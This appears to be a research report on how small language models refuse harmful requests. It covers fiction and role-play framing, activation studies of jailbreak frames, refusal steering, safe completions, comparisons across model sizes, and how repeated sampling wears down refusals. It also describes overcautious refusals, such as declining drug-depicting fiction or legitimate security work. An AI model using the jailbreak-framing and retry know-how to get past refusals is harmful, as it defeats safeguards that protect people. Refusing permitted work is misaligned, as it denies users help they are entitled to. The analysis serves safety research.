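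Both companies would presumably want a model to write the dinner-party death. Whether it should write the accurate confession depends on the content under OpenAI's rule, while Anthropic calls for a judgement based on how dangerous the method is and who is likely to be asking.

Neither company wants a model to ignore the framing. OpenAI wants a model to refuse tips for getting away with shoplifting but to explain common methods to a shopkeeper who wants to prevent it, and accepts that a thief could use the same explanation. It also wants a model to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb as a geometry question, but not for a user who says they are buying the explosives. A model that ignored the stated purpose would handle one of those two requests wrongly. OpenAI also says a model shouldn't ask users about their intent to decide whether to refuse, so a model can't settle the novelist's case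 by asking.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents its rules as a public framework and a target, not as a claim that OpenAI's models already behave this way. Anthropic gives a similar warning in *Claude's new constitution* (an announcement reposted by two employees, Zac and Drake). Neither company's rules govern the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that supply most of the evidence on small models. Still, the rules show that two major developers expect a fictional setting to change some answers but not others, which is a difficult distinction for a small model to learn from examples.

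### Two cues that nearly cancel

The refusal margin adds up the opposing effects of the harmful content and the story. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harmful content of the novelist's request adds 3.0 to the margin and the story subtracts 2.8. The margin is then 0.2, and at $T = 1$ the model refuses 55% of the time. If slightly different wording makes the story subtract 3.3 instead, the margin becomes −0.3 and the model refuses 43% of the time.

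Both cues in this example are strong. With a margin of 3.0, the model would refuse 95% of the time, and with a margin of −2.8, it would refuse 6% of the time. An even split can therefore come from two strong signals in conflict, not only from the model having little information about the request.

In the next table, the story cue stays at −2.8 while the harm cue rises as the novelist asks for more. All the numbers are invented.

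| Request | Harm cue | Margin | Refusals at $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death scene with no method | 0.5 | −2.3 | 9% |
| Confession that names a poison | 2.0 | −0.8 | 31% |
| Confession with some practical detail | 3.0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Confession with a full working method | 5.5 | 2.7 | 94% |

This imaginary model does roughly what its developers would want at the two ends. But if the margin rises gradually between them, it must cross zero somewhere, and a request at that point has an even chance of being refused. More training could move the crossing point or make the rise steeper, so that fewer requests fall near it. The near-even cases would disappear only if the margin jumped from clearly negative to clearly positive between one wording and the next.

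In a real model, the story cue probably comes more from the whole setting than from individual words. Zhang and colleagues found that single words suggesting fiction didn't reliably reduce refusals in Qwen3.5-4B. Complete role-play settings have a much larger effect.

### Refusal weakens while the harm signal remains

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested such settings most directly in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. For each of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and kind of output requested. They then put both versions into four role-play frames, each made up of a persona, a scenario and closing instructions.

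The frames imitated professional or academic work rather than fiction, such as analyzing historical cases. The results therefore apply to fiction only by analogy, though a novelist's request also puts harmful content in an invented situation.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 14B, which is slightly too large to count as small here. Without a frame, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With a frame, they refused between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over the four frames. For Llama and the Qwen models, the framed prompts also lacked the usual system message (a general instruction placed before the request), so the frame may not explain the whole drop. Gemma had no system message in either condition.

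To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Call it $r$ without the frame and $\delta$ with it. The score

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

measures how much of the original difference remains along its original direction. A score of 1 means that the difference is as strong as before, and 0 means that none of it remains in that direction. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the score over the tokens of the request, and again over the template tokens that come just before the response.

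The researchers focused on harmful requests that a model had refused without the frame. Among those it no longer refused with the frame, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 over the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 just before the response. These are AdvBench results for the three models that still refused some framed requests. The researchers call the pattern "safety-relay attenuation" because the distinction between harmful and harmless content seems to weaken on its way to the point where it would affect the response. The pattern agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

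The score can fall because the difference between harmful and harmless requests gets smaller or because it points in another direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and $r$, then

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert}\cos\theta.$$

In Gemma, the difference kept about 95% of its original length over the request but only 25% just before the response. The corresponding scores, 0.802 and 0.114, imply that its cosine with the original direction fell from roughly 0.85 to 0.46, so it had also turned well away from that direction. These cosines are approximate because the published figures are averages.

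Requests that a model still refused within the frame had an average score of 0.26 to 0.30 just before the response, higher than the requests it stopped refusing but far below 1. These refusals may therefore rest on a much weaker signal than the original refusals did, which could leave them closer to the boundary between refusing and complying. This evidence is only suggestive, because the scores are group averages and don't measure how close any single request was to that boundary.

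Chowdhury and colleagues also changed the activations directly. When they added the missing difference back just before the response, the best settings restored refusal in 100% of the affected requests. When they removed the signal from requests without a frame, up to 96.8% of the refusals disappeared. These percentages are probably optimistic, because they built and tested the changes on the same requests and reported selected settings. The results still show that activations at this point can determine whether the model refuses.

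### The parts of a frame depend on each other

To find out which parts of the frames mattered, the researchers tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and closing instructions on 457 pairs of requests. This time, they handled the system message the same way throughout. Without the persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. On average, the scenario and the closing instructions each had less effect without the other. Adding the persona to both raised harmful compliance by another 12.4 points.

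The novelist example is limited because it assumes that the story always subtracts 2.8, whatever else the prompt contains. In a real model, the weight of a story cue could depend on the wording around it. If so, testing one fictional setting would not give a fixed number to subtract from another request's margin.

However, cues can appear to interact when measured in percentage points even if their effects on the margin simply add, because refusal rates change most near the boundary. From a starting margin of 4, a cue that subtracts 2.5 lowers refusals from 98% to 82%, and a second cue of the same size lowers them to 27%. The second drop is more than three times as large, although both cues shift the margin equally. The averages that Chowdhury and colleagues report could reflect this effect, a real interaction inside the model, or both.

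The researchers also kept the prompt the same and shifted the activations just before the response towards their average when a given part is absent. The table shows by how many percentage points this raised refusals on held-out AdvBench requests.

| Part whose effect they reversed | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, persona absent | 59.2 | 74.6 | 36.1 | 13.9 |
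| Scenario, persona present | 18.8 | 79.9 | 14.0 | 0.2 |
| Closing instructions, persona absent | 33.1 | 31.9 | 6.9 | 37.5 |
| Closing instructions, persona present | 1.4 | 13.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Persona | 4.4 | 21.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Reversing the effect of the scenario or the closing instructions restored some refusals in every model when the persona was absent, but often did very little when it was present. The main exception was Gemma, where reversing the scenario's effect worked slightly better.

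Reversing the scenario's effect restored refusals of harmful requests, but it also raised refusals of their harmless counterparts, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. In Gemma, the change seems to have made the model refuse almost everything, much as pushing along the refusal direction did in the tests by Joad and colleagues. The method is therefore useful for establishing a cause, but it would be a poor safeguard because it also blocks harmless requests from novelists.

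To trace the scenario's effect more closely in Llama, the researchers replaced the output of three attention heads, which carry information between tokens, with the output recorded when the scenario was absent. This reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6) on requests set aside for testing. When the scenario was absent, substituting the output recorded with it present raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points.

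They then tested whether these heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it, which would also matter for fiction. Copying the heads' output from "carry out" prompts into "analyse" prompts lowered harmful compliance by 43.8 to 59.4 points. But copying output between two wordings of the "analyse" instruction also changed compliance. The heads seem to respond to the wording, and they found no stable signal for whether the model should do something or only discuss it.

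Another weakness is that nobody outside the study checked the quality of the harmless counterparts. The researchers found two faulty pairs in AdvBench, including one whose supposedly harmless counterpart was still harmful. Removing both pairs changed each result on the reserved requests by at most 0.81 points.

Strengthening the refusal signal may not be enough to overcome a frame. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *REINS* that the model can still have strong support for a harmful continuation. Their method therefore suppresses the features that support the harmful answer and separately strengthens features linked to refusing. In the margin formula, this lowers $z_a$ and raises $z_r$. They report fewer harmful responses and more refusals on Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. Some earlier methods had only appeared to make the models safer, because they reduced the output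 to broken text.

### When people disagree about the right answer

A refusal rate is hard to interpret when refusing may have been the mistake. Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Always Refuse*, pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards refusing by adding a refusal direction to its activations. In their example, a jailbreak prompt asks for a novel about a fictional US president with an addiction. The unaltered model wrote a scene in which the president injects heroin, and the researchers marked it as unsafe. The altered model replied that it couldn't write a novel depicting illegal substances, and they marked this refusal as safe.

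The prompt comes from a collection of jailbreaks, so a reader might reasonably distrust the person who wrote it. But the printed part of the response depicts drug use without explaining how to make or obtain a drug. By Anthropic's standard, refusing any novel that depicts illegal substances looks overcautious. OpenAI's ban on detailed instructions for illicit activities doesn't cover a scene that only depicts drug use.

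This choice of label affects the results. Borah and colleagues tested 2,000 prompts classed as harmful and 210 classed as harmless. Their method raised refusals from 45.1% to 68.6% of the harmful prompts and from 5.2% to 7.1% of the harmless ones (from about 11 to about 15 prompts). If the harmful set includes requests for novels that a model should be willing to write, refusing them is wrongly counted as a gain in safety, and the method would cause more mistaken refusals than the roughly four added among the harmless prompts.

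The method's successes and failures also don't match well with the goal of withholding usable detail. Borah and colleagues say that it worked well on historical revisionism and defamatory fiction, where the unsafe intent was explicit, and that its failures typically involved technical knowledge, such as chemical mixtures. For fiction, developers would want almost the opposite, a model that is freer to depict harm but more cautious about explaining how to cause it.

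Judge models' verdicts differ much less when the user openly requests practical help. To test REINS, Ding and colleagues built GUISE, a set of 900 harmful prompts placed inside plausible roles or tasks, each with a harmless counterpart in the same setting. One prompt presents money laundering as a way to fund an independent film, while its counterpart is about legitimate marketing. One judge model reviewed the responses and another rechecked the accepted ones. A person had to review only 2.9% because the verdicts differed or confidence was low, and the original verdict was wrong in 1.0%.

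That agreement doesn't settle how to label a fictional scene. The film is only background to a request for real-world help, and the prompt doesn't ask for a script. The selection process also made ambiguous cases less likely, because a language model kept rewriting prompts whose responses were weak or not harmful enough. The matched prompts also differ clearly, since the harmless one drops the crime altogether. They test whether a model can distinguish laundering from marketing, which is easier than distinguishing a depiction of laundering from instructions for it.

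Disagreement can also enter a model through its training data. Suppose that a share $q$ of the training responses to a group of requests are refusals and the rest are answers, and that the model has no way to tell the requests apart. If $p$ is the model's refusal probability, ordinary training on example responses minimises

$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. If 55% of the examples are refusals, training pushes the model towards refusing 55% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. The model would then be close to a coin-flip because the people who wrote the examples disagreed. This is an idealised calculation. Preference training uses a different objective, and a real model can usually find some difference between two prompts. But it gives a reason to expect mixed answers where the guidance is itself mixed, as Larsen suggested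 for requests about copyrighted text.

### Writing the scene without the method

A model can also write the poisoning scene but leave the method vague. OpenAI introduced this approach, called "safe completions", in August 2025. It trains a model to make its response safe rather than to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse.

OpenAI gives several examples of this. If a user asks for an explicit sex scene on a train, the model responds that it can't be explicit and writes a non-graphic version. If a user asks how to make methamphetamine, the model can give a general overview of the drug and its dangers but no quantities, temperatures or times. The equivalent for the novelist would be a tense confession in which the host admits to the poisoning but the narration leaves out the preparation.

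Under the definitions used for refusal rates, a response that writes the novelist's scene but leaves out a working method could count as compliant if the novelist wanted only a good scene, or as partial if the novelist mainly wanted the method.

Adding this option also changes the coin-flip probabilities. Suppose a full answer scores 0, a refusal scores the same as the old margin, and the safe version scores 2.0. These numbers are again invented, and the softmax uses $T = 1$.

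| Story cue | Options available | Refusal | Safe version | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.8 | Refuse or answer | 55% | – | 45% |
| −2.8 | All three | 13% | 77% | 10% |
| −3.3 | Refuse or answer | 43% | – | 57% |
| −3.3 | All three | 8% | 81% | 11% |

Refusal and the full answer are still almost tied, but together they make up less than a quarter of the responses. Changing the story cue now moves the share of full answers by only about one percentage point, down from 12. This depends on the model strongly preferring the safe version. If the safe version had the same score as the full answer, each of the three responses would appear roughly a third of the time, and the model would be less predictable than before.

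There are good reasons not to rely on a model to write the scene and leave out the harmful detail. A refusal is often established within a few tokens, whereas a model that begins a scene has to avoid harmful detail until the last line. It also has to identify which details are usable, and a small model may reproduce a dangerous fact without being able to assess how much it would help someone do harm. An opening disclaimer doesn't solve this. OpenAI counts a response as a violation if it denies any intent to help with a bomb and then supplies the calculation.

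Several safe responses might also add up to something unsafe. The novelist could ask about the poison for one chapter, the symptoms for another and the investigation for a third. Anthropic notes that harmful tasks can be split into innocent-looking pieces, and suggests that thinking about general policies rather than single replies can help.

The writer also benefits from knowing what the model left out. Anthropic counts it as a failure if Claude helps with a watered-down version of a task without saying so, and wants it to be open about what it isn't doing. A novelist who gets a vague scene with no explanation may take it for bad writing and keep asking. OpenAI's train example avoids this by stating the limit before the story begins. But an automatic scorer that searches for refusal phrases could count the response as a refusal because of that statement.

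### How many mixed requests come out nearly even?

In a test by Borah and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused 45.1% of the harmful prompts, many of which used some kind of disguise. That figure is an average over prompts, so it doesn't show how many of them the model would refuse about half the time.

Other tests produced results far from an even split. Chowdhury and colleagues' frames reduced refusals to 10.4% or less. GUISE drew harmful responses from Qwen3.5-4B-Base 90.3% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because Ding and colleagues revised the prompts to raise it, and a "base" model is one that developers haven't yet trained as a chat assistant.

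The near-even split for requests that mix fiction with harm is therefore a reasonable inference from several separate findings, not a measured general rate. A setting can weaken refusal without removing the internal signal of harm, some prompts fall near the refusal boundary, and people disagree about which fictional requests a model should answer. None of these findings gives the share of mixed requests with a refusal probability between 40% and 60%.

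A simple calculation suggests that mixed requests could fall near a coin-flip much more often than direct requests, but still less than half the time. Suppose that the harm cue averages 3.0 and the story cue −2.8, and that each varies independently between requests, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The margin, which is the sum of the two cues, then averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. At $T = 1$, about 22% of mixed requests would fall in the coin-flip region, compared with about 0.4% of requests with the harm cue alone. So even if the cues nearly cancelled on average, almost four in five mixed requests would lean clearly towards either refusal or compliance.

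Measuring what share of these prompts are refused about half the time would require many responses to each prompt at a fixed temperature. With 100 responses and a refusal rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points, which is barely enough to place one prompt in the 40% to 60% range. The prompt set would also need versions of the same scene with increasing amounts of usable detail, and a separate label for responses that write the scene but omit the method. Without that label, a model that reliably wrote the scene without the method, as the novelist needed, could be recorded as sometimes refusing and sometimes complying.

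## Are refusals more fragile in small models than in large ones?

Many very small models answer plain harmful requests far more often than large models do, but some small models refuse more than their larger relatives. It is much less clear whether small models are also more likely to give different answers to the same request. The available tests can't isolate the effect of size because training differs so much between models.

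"Small models have weaker refusals" combines three claims that need different evidence. To show that small models refuse less often, a researcher has to send the same harmful requests to models of different sizes and score the responses the same way. The test also needs harmless requests, because a model could score perfectly by refusing everything. To show that refusals vary more in small models, the researcher has to send each request many times or in many wordings. To show that small size causes these differences, the researcher would have to train models of several sizes on the same data with the same method.

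### Plain harmful requests

The largest comparison covers only small models, with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 chat models from 15 families on 70 harmful questions, first asked plainly and then with 11 kinds of jailbreak. The models used greedy decoding, and a classifier labelled each response as harmful or safe. On the plain questions, 22 of the 59 models (37.3%) gave harmful answers more than half the time.

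Models of similar size gave very different results. Two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 mini gave harmful answers to 14.3% and 17.1% of the plain questions, and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 did so for 21.4% and 27.1%. Seven versions of TinyLlama, all with 1.1 billion parameters, ranged from 47.1% to 72.9%. Six of those seven are among the 22 models that gave harmful answers to more than half of the questions, so the overall rate of 37.3% depends partly on how many versions of each model the researchers included.

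Grouping the published results by size gives this picture.

| Parameters | Models tested | Harmful answers more than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 12 | 5 (42%) |
| 1 billion to under 3 billion | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| 3 to 5 billion | 12 | 1 (8%) |

The largest group did much better than the other two, but eight of its 12 models belong to the Phi, Qwen and Llama families. Qwen's three older models with 0.5 billion parameters also did well, giving harmful answers only 10% to 13% of the time. The improvement at 3 billion parameters could therefore reflect who made the models as much as how large they are.

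Wang and colleagues report almost no correlation between model size and vulnerability (a rank correlation of +0.11). That figure averages the plain questions with all the jailbreaks, two of which worked noticeably better on larger models, so an advantage for larger models on plain questions could be lost in the average.

The researchers also tested two larger models for comparison. StableLM 2 12B, which is at the upper limit of "small" as used here, gave harmful answers to 18.6% of the plain questions. Two 1.6-billion-parameter versions did so for 75.7% and 61.4%. In the Qwen3 family, the rate was 35.7% at 0.6 billion parameters, 24.3% at 1.7 billion, 22.9% at 4 billion and 20.0% at 14 billion. With only 70 questions, the differences between the last three could easily be chance. In the SmolLM family, the rate rose with size, from 48.6% at 135 million parameters to 71.4% at 1.7 billion.

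A model can have a low rate of harmful answers without refusing. The classifier also counts irrelevant or confused responses as safe, which can make the weakest models look better than they are. Some of the smallest families resisted elaborate jailbreaks better than plain requests, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to a limited ability to follow instructions. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) separates irrelevant or confused responses from safe ones. On one set of altered prompts, Gemma 3 4B gave no harmful answers, but 96.3% of its responses were irrelevant or confused.

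The weakest models' harmful answers may also be less useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Most of the more vulnerable model families in Wang and colleagues' test tended to repeat themselves, and one TinyLlama model answered a violent request with variations on one generic phrase. The two larger models repeated themselves much less and could give more detailed instructions.

### Larger and smaller models from the same family

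In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) counted how often three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models, refused to introduce a common security flaw into safe Python programs. They wanted to use the flawed programs as training data for software that detects such flaws. They took 20 programs from the PromSec dataset and 50 from the SafeCoder dataset, and ran each request three times.

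| Programs | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromSec (longer web applications) | 0% refused | 73.3% refused | 100% refused |
| SafeCoder (short snippets) | 6.7% refused | 4.7% refused | 100% refused |

Refusals increased with each step up in model size on the longer programs, but on the short snippets the 7B model refused about as rarely as the 3B model. The instruction followed the same pattern in both sets, so the surrounding code must have caused the difference. Carleo and colleagues suggest that longer programs look more like the harmful examples used in safety training.

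They also suggest that smaller models receive less safety training, but caution that results from one model family can't settle the question. The 14B model's perfect score isn't clearly an advantage, since the model refused a task that has a legitimate use.

Two studies of general chat models found no consistent effect of model size. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open models on harmful and harmless prompts. The harmful-answer rates below are from its results on OR-Bench's toxic prompts.

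| Models compared | Source | Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Li and colleagues | Refusals | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3 8B and 32B | Li and colleagues | Refusals | 68.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Al Hasan and Biswas | Harmful answers | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 72B | Al Hasan and Biswas | Harmful answers | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B and 32B (distilled) | Al Hasan and Biswas | Harmful answers | 29.7% | 15.7% |

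The smaller model did better in both Llama comparisons, and the larger one did better in the DeepSeek comparison. Both Qwen differences are small enough to be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B refused more often than any other model Li and colleagues tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.3 (87.5%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (85.5%).

The gap between the two Llama 3.1 models was widest on defamation and elections, where people are more likely to disagree about what a model should refuse. On elections, the 8B model refused every request and the 70B model refused 60%. But the 70B model also refused only 67% of requests about weapons that could kill many people, compared with 100% for the 8B model. Each of these categories had only 10 to 13 prompts.

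Results on harmless prompts help explain these differences. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, the larger Llama model refused 0.3% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and the smaller one refused 3.7%. Since the larger model also gave more harmful answers, it seems to refuse less in general, and its refusal margin may be lower for both kinds of prompt. The larger DeepSeek model gave fewer harmful answers without refusing more harmless prompts, so it seems better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. A refusal rate on harmful prompts alone would not distinguish a change in how much a model refuses overall from a change in how well it separates the two kinds of prompt.

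Results from other models also depend more on the family than on size. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation*, Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 91.0% of the unaltered harmful prompts, compared with 12.0% for Gemma 2 9B and 7.3% for Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the three. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports slightly fewer refusals from Pixtral Large than from the older, smaller Pixtral 12B.

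Many models below about 3 billion parameters therefore refuse less often than larger models. But among models of 7 billion parameters or more, whether the smaller or the larger model refuses less often depends on the model family and the request.

### Do small models change their answers more often?

How much a model's answers can vary depends partly on how often it refuses. If a model refuses prompt $i$ with probability $p_i$, the chance that one of two runs is a refusal and the other isn't is $2p_i(1-p_i)$. Averaged over all prompts, this chance cannot exceed

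$$2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}),$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the model's average refusal rate. With the refusal rates that Li and colleagues found, two runs of Llama 3.1 8B would disagree on at most about 16% of prompts on average, and two runs of the 70B model on at most about 35%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the models really waver. They show that a model can have more flips simply because its average refusal rate is closer to 50%, so a fair comparison of consistency has to take that rate into account.

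In Carleo and colleagues' tests at a temperature of 0.2, the 14B model refused all 70 requests in all three runs, and the 3B model never refused any of the longer programs. Each model was therefore perfectly consistent on the longer programs. The 7B model refused about three quarters of them, so its answers could vary the most between runs.

Repeated-run tests offer little evidence that refusals are more fragile in small models. Larsen tested only models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. In Howard and colleagues' high-temperature tests, the only large model had the lowest result, and Gemma 4 E2B kept more of its refusals than the larger E4B.

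Small differences between models may also be measurement noise. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that between 1.0% and 4.3% of refusal labels changed when the same tests were rerun with greedy decoding. A gap of two or three percentage points between a small and a large model would therefore mean little without repeated measurements of both.

Zhang and colleagues' synonym test gives the clearest comparison across sizes, here on harmful prompts that five Qwen3.5 models had refused. The table shows how many prompts from the toxic part of OR-Bench each model refused before the synonym change, and how far its refusal rate fell afterward. The last column shows the fall on XSTest's harmful prompts.

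| Qwen3.5 model | OR-Bench prompts refused | Fall in refusals, OR-Bench | Fall in refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 445 | 15.7 points | 16.4 points |
| 2B | 596 | 19.5 points | 17.8 points |
| 4B | 619 | 11.4 points | 24.2 points |
| 9B | 620 | 9.1 points | 21.4 points |
| 27B | 623 | 7.6 points | 24.2 points |

On OR-Bench, refusals became steadily less sensitive to the synonym from 2 billion parameters upwards. The 0.8B model breaks the pattern, perhaps because it refused fewer prompts. The prompts it did refuse may be the most obviously harmful, which would make those refusals harder to change. The XSTest results show no improvement with size, but each figure is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so they don't rule one out.

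Refusals from the smallest model may also have been less complete. A guard model rated 24.1% of the 0.8B model's original responses to OR-Bench prompts as harmful, even though these responses had been counted as refusals. The figure was 3.8% for the 2B model and at most 0.2% for the larger ones. Either the smallest model often declined and then gave harmful content, or the guard model misclassified its responses.

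These results are moderate evidence that rewording affects refusals more in very small models, at least in one model family and on one benchmark. They don't show that a small model is more likely than a large one to change its answer when the wording stays the same.

### Inconsistent refusals in a frontier model

Large models are not consistent either, as Heverin's tests of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o showed. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) provides a more recent example. It describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in more than 50 of its own code repositories.

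Cloudflare's team reports that Mythos Preview initially refused to search one project for vulnerabilities, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. In another case, it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a program demonstrating that someone could exploit them. Framing the request differently produced a different answer. The team also reports that the same request could produce different outcomes in different runs.

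Anthropic supplied this version of the model without the extra safeguards it adds to its generally available models, so the refusals came from the model's own training, not a separate filter. Cloudflare concludes that the refusals were real but too inconsistent to serve as a complete safety boundary.

The account gives no refusal rates, so it can't show whether Mythos Preview is more or less consistent than an 8-billion-parameter model. The requests were also unusually ambiguous, because a program that demonstrates a vulnerability can help a company repair its software or help an attacker break into it. Cloudflare was working on its own code, so many of the refusals were probably mistakes. Still, even one of the most capable models available is evidently inconsistent about some requests.

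### What could explain a size effect?

One possible explanation is that small models lack the capacity to recognise harm. Among the models Wang and colleagues tested, those that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, gave fewer harmful answers to plain requests (rank correlation of −0.71). Models trained on more text also did better (−0.49). But developers who can afford to train a more capable small model may also spend more on safety, so these correlations don't show that capability itself reduces harmful answers.

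Other evidence suggests that recognising plainly harmful requests doesn't require a large model. Azizi and colleagues used probes to identify harmful prompts almost perfectly from the activations of a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

Small models can also learn to refuse much more often. Wang and colleagues gave three vulnerable models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, extra training on jailbreak attempts. The average rate of harmful answers across plain requests and jailbreaks fell from 58% to 10%. One was the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM chat model that had answered 75.7% of plain harmful requests. The training hardly helped against a jailbreak that builds up over several turns, and the average doesn't show whether the models began to refuse harmless requests.

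Capacity may matter more when a model has to distinguish a harmful request from a similar harmless one. In the Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families, the larger models refused fewer harmless OR-Bench prompts than the smaller ones, but only the larger DeepSeek model also gave clearly fewer harmful answers. Guard models may show a similar pattern. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that guard models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters were generally easier to mislead than 8-billion-parameter versions from the same families.

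Differences in safety training have large effects even when model size stays the same. A 2-billion-parameter version of MiniCPM trained only on example responses gave harmful answers to 18.6% of plain requests. A version that also went through direct preference optimisation did so for 45.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second stage rewarded helpfulness without including enough examples of harmful requests. They noticed that models trained this way often began to refuse and then complied.

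Preference training doesn't always have this effect. In H2O-Danube, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, the rate of harmful answers to plain requests barely changed, from 61.4% before the training to 60.0% after. The content of the training data probably matters more than the method.

Distillation could also weaken refusals if the smaller model learns to imitate a larger model's useful answers but sees few of its refusals. Wang and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 27.1% of plain requests, while a 7-billion-parameter version did so for 51.4%. In most of their reasoning traces, the models began by trying to work out how to answer the harmful question. The larger model did worse, so size doesn't explain this result.

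Two other distilled models with 1.5 billion parameters learned from examples that included reasoning about safety. Across plain requests and jailbreaks, they gave harmful answers 6.7% and 1.6% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the DeepSeek model of the same size. So distillation doesn't have to weaken refusals if the training examples cover harmful requests.

Compression has less support as an explanation. Quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's parameters with less numerical precision, slightly reduced the average success of attacks on Qwen2.5 models. The best method lowered it by 15.9%. The reduction was largest for attacks that use the model's internal calculations to find an effective string of text, possibly because quantisation disrupts those calculations. These results come from one series of models and don't show whether compression makes ordinary refusals less reliable.

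Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a developer's training choices matter more than scale, because refusal behaviour was more alike within model families than between them. Their test of this difference isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.07$ for needless refusals and $p = 0.14$ for harmful answers). It also provides little evidence about scale, because the published result for needless refusals can be reproduced from just three generations of Llama and three of Qwen, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Even within the Llama family, the rate of needless refusals rose from 6.6% to 17.1% and then fell to 8.6% over three generations.

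Comparing models of similar size supports their conclusion more strongly. Among the audit's models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the rate of harmful answers on OR-Bench ranged from 0% to 29.7%, while two sizes from the same family differed by at most 14 points. The exact figures are uncertain because the audit's two judge models often disagreed about which answers were harmful. The harmful-answer rates from the two judges had a correlation of only 0.36 across models, compared with 0.99 for needless refusals.

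Size may still contribute, especially among the smallest models. Most of the increase in refusals across the Qwen3.5 family came between 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 models also showed their largest improvement below 2 billion. But developers can change the training data or method from one size to the next, so a steady trend within a family doesn't prove that size is the cause. For now, a model's training predicts how often it will refuse better than its parameter count does, and testing the model directly is better than relying on either.

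## How far can refusals be relied on as a safety layer?

Refusals stop most people who ask a small model only once, in plain words, for something harmful. They are much less effective against someone who keeps asking. They offer little protection against someone who controls the copy of the model, because fine-tuning and compression can both change how often it refuses. A second layer, such as a guard model, helps most if it catches the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, but there is reason to doubt that it always does.

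### Repeated requests

If a model answers a harmful request with probability $p$, and a user sends that request $n$ times in separate conversations, the chance of at least one answer is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If the chance $p$ of getting past a refusal is 2% per try, the chance of succeeding at least once is about 18% after 10 tries, passes 50% at the 35th, and reaches about 64% after 50. These figures assume that the tries are independent, as they are when each response is sampled with a new random seed. Under greedy decoding, repeating the request would gain the user very little.

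The formula uses the probability for a single prompt, but most benchmarks report an average over many prompts. For example, two models might each refuse 98% of the time on a set of 1,000 harmful prompts. Model A always answers 20 and never answers the other 980, while Model B answers each prompt 2% of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate | 98% | 98% |
| Prompts answered after one try each | 20 | about 20 |
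| Prompts answered after 50 tries each | 20 | about 636 |
| Chance that an answered prompt gets an answer again next time | 100% | 2% |

If 1,000 people each send one of these prompts and give up when the model refuses, the two models answer about the same number. But if one person keeps retrying the same request, model B will probably answer within 50 tries, while model A will never answer unless the request is among the 20 it answers.

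The two models also need different remedies. A developer can look for model A's 20 prompts and train it to refuse them. Model B has no specific weak prompts, so the developer would have to raise the refusal margin on all prompts or limit the number of tries. A limit of five tries would cut the chance of an answer from 64% to about 10% for model B, but would make no difference for model A.

For a given average answer rate, retrying gets the most prompts answered when the failures are spread evenly over the prompts, and the fewest when a few prompts account for all of them. If a model answers 2% of the time on average, trying each prompt 50 times would get an answer to about 64% of prompts in the first case and 2% in the second. Most models fall somewhere between these extremes.

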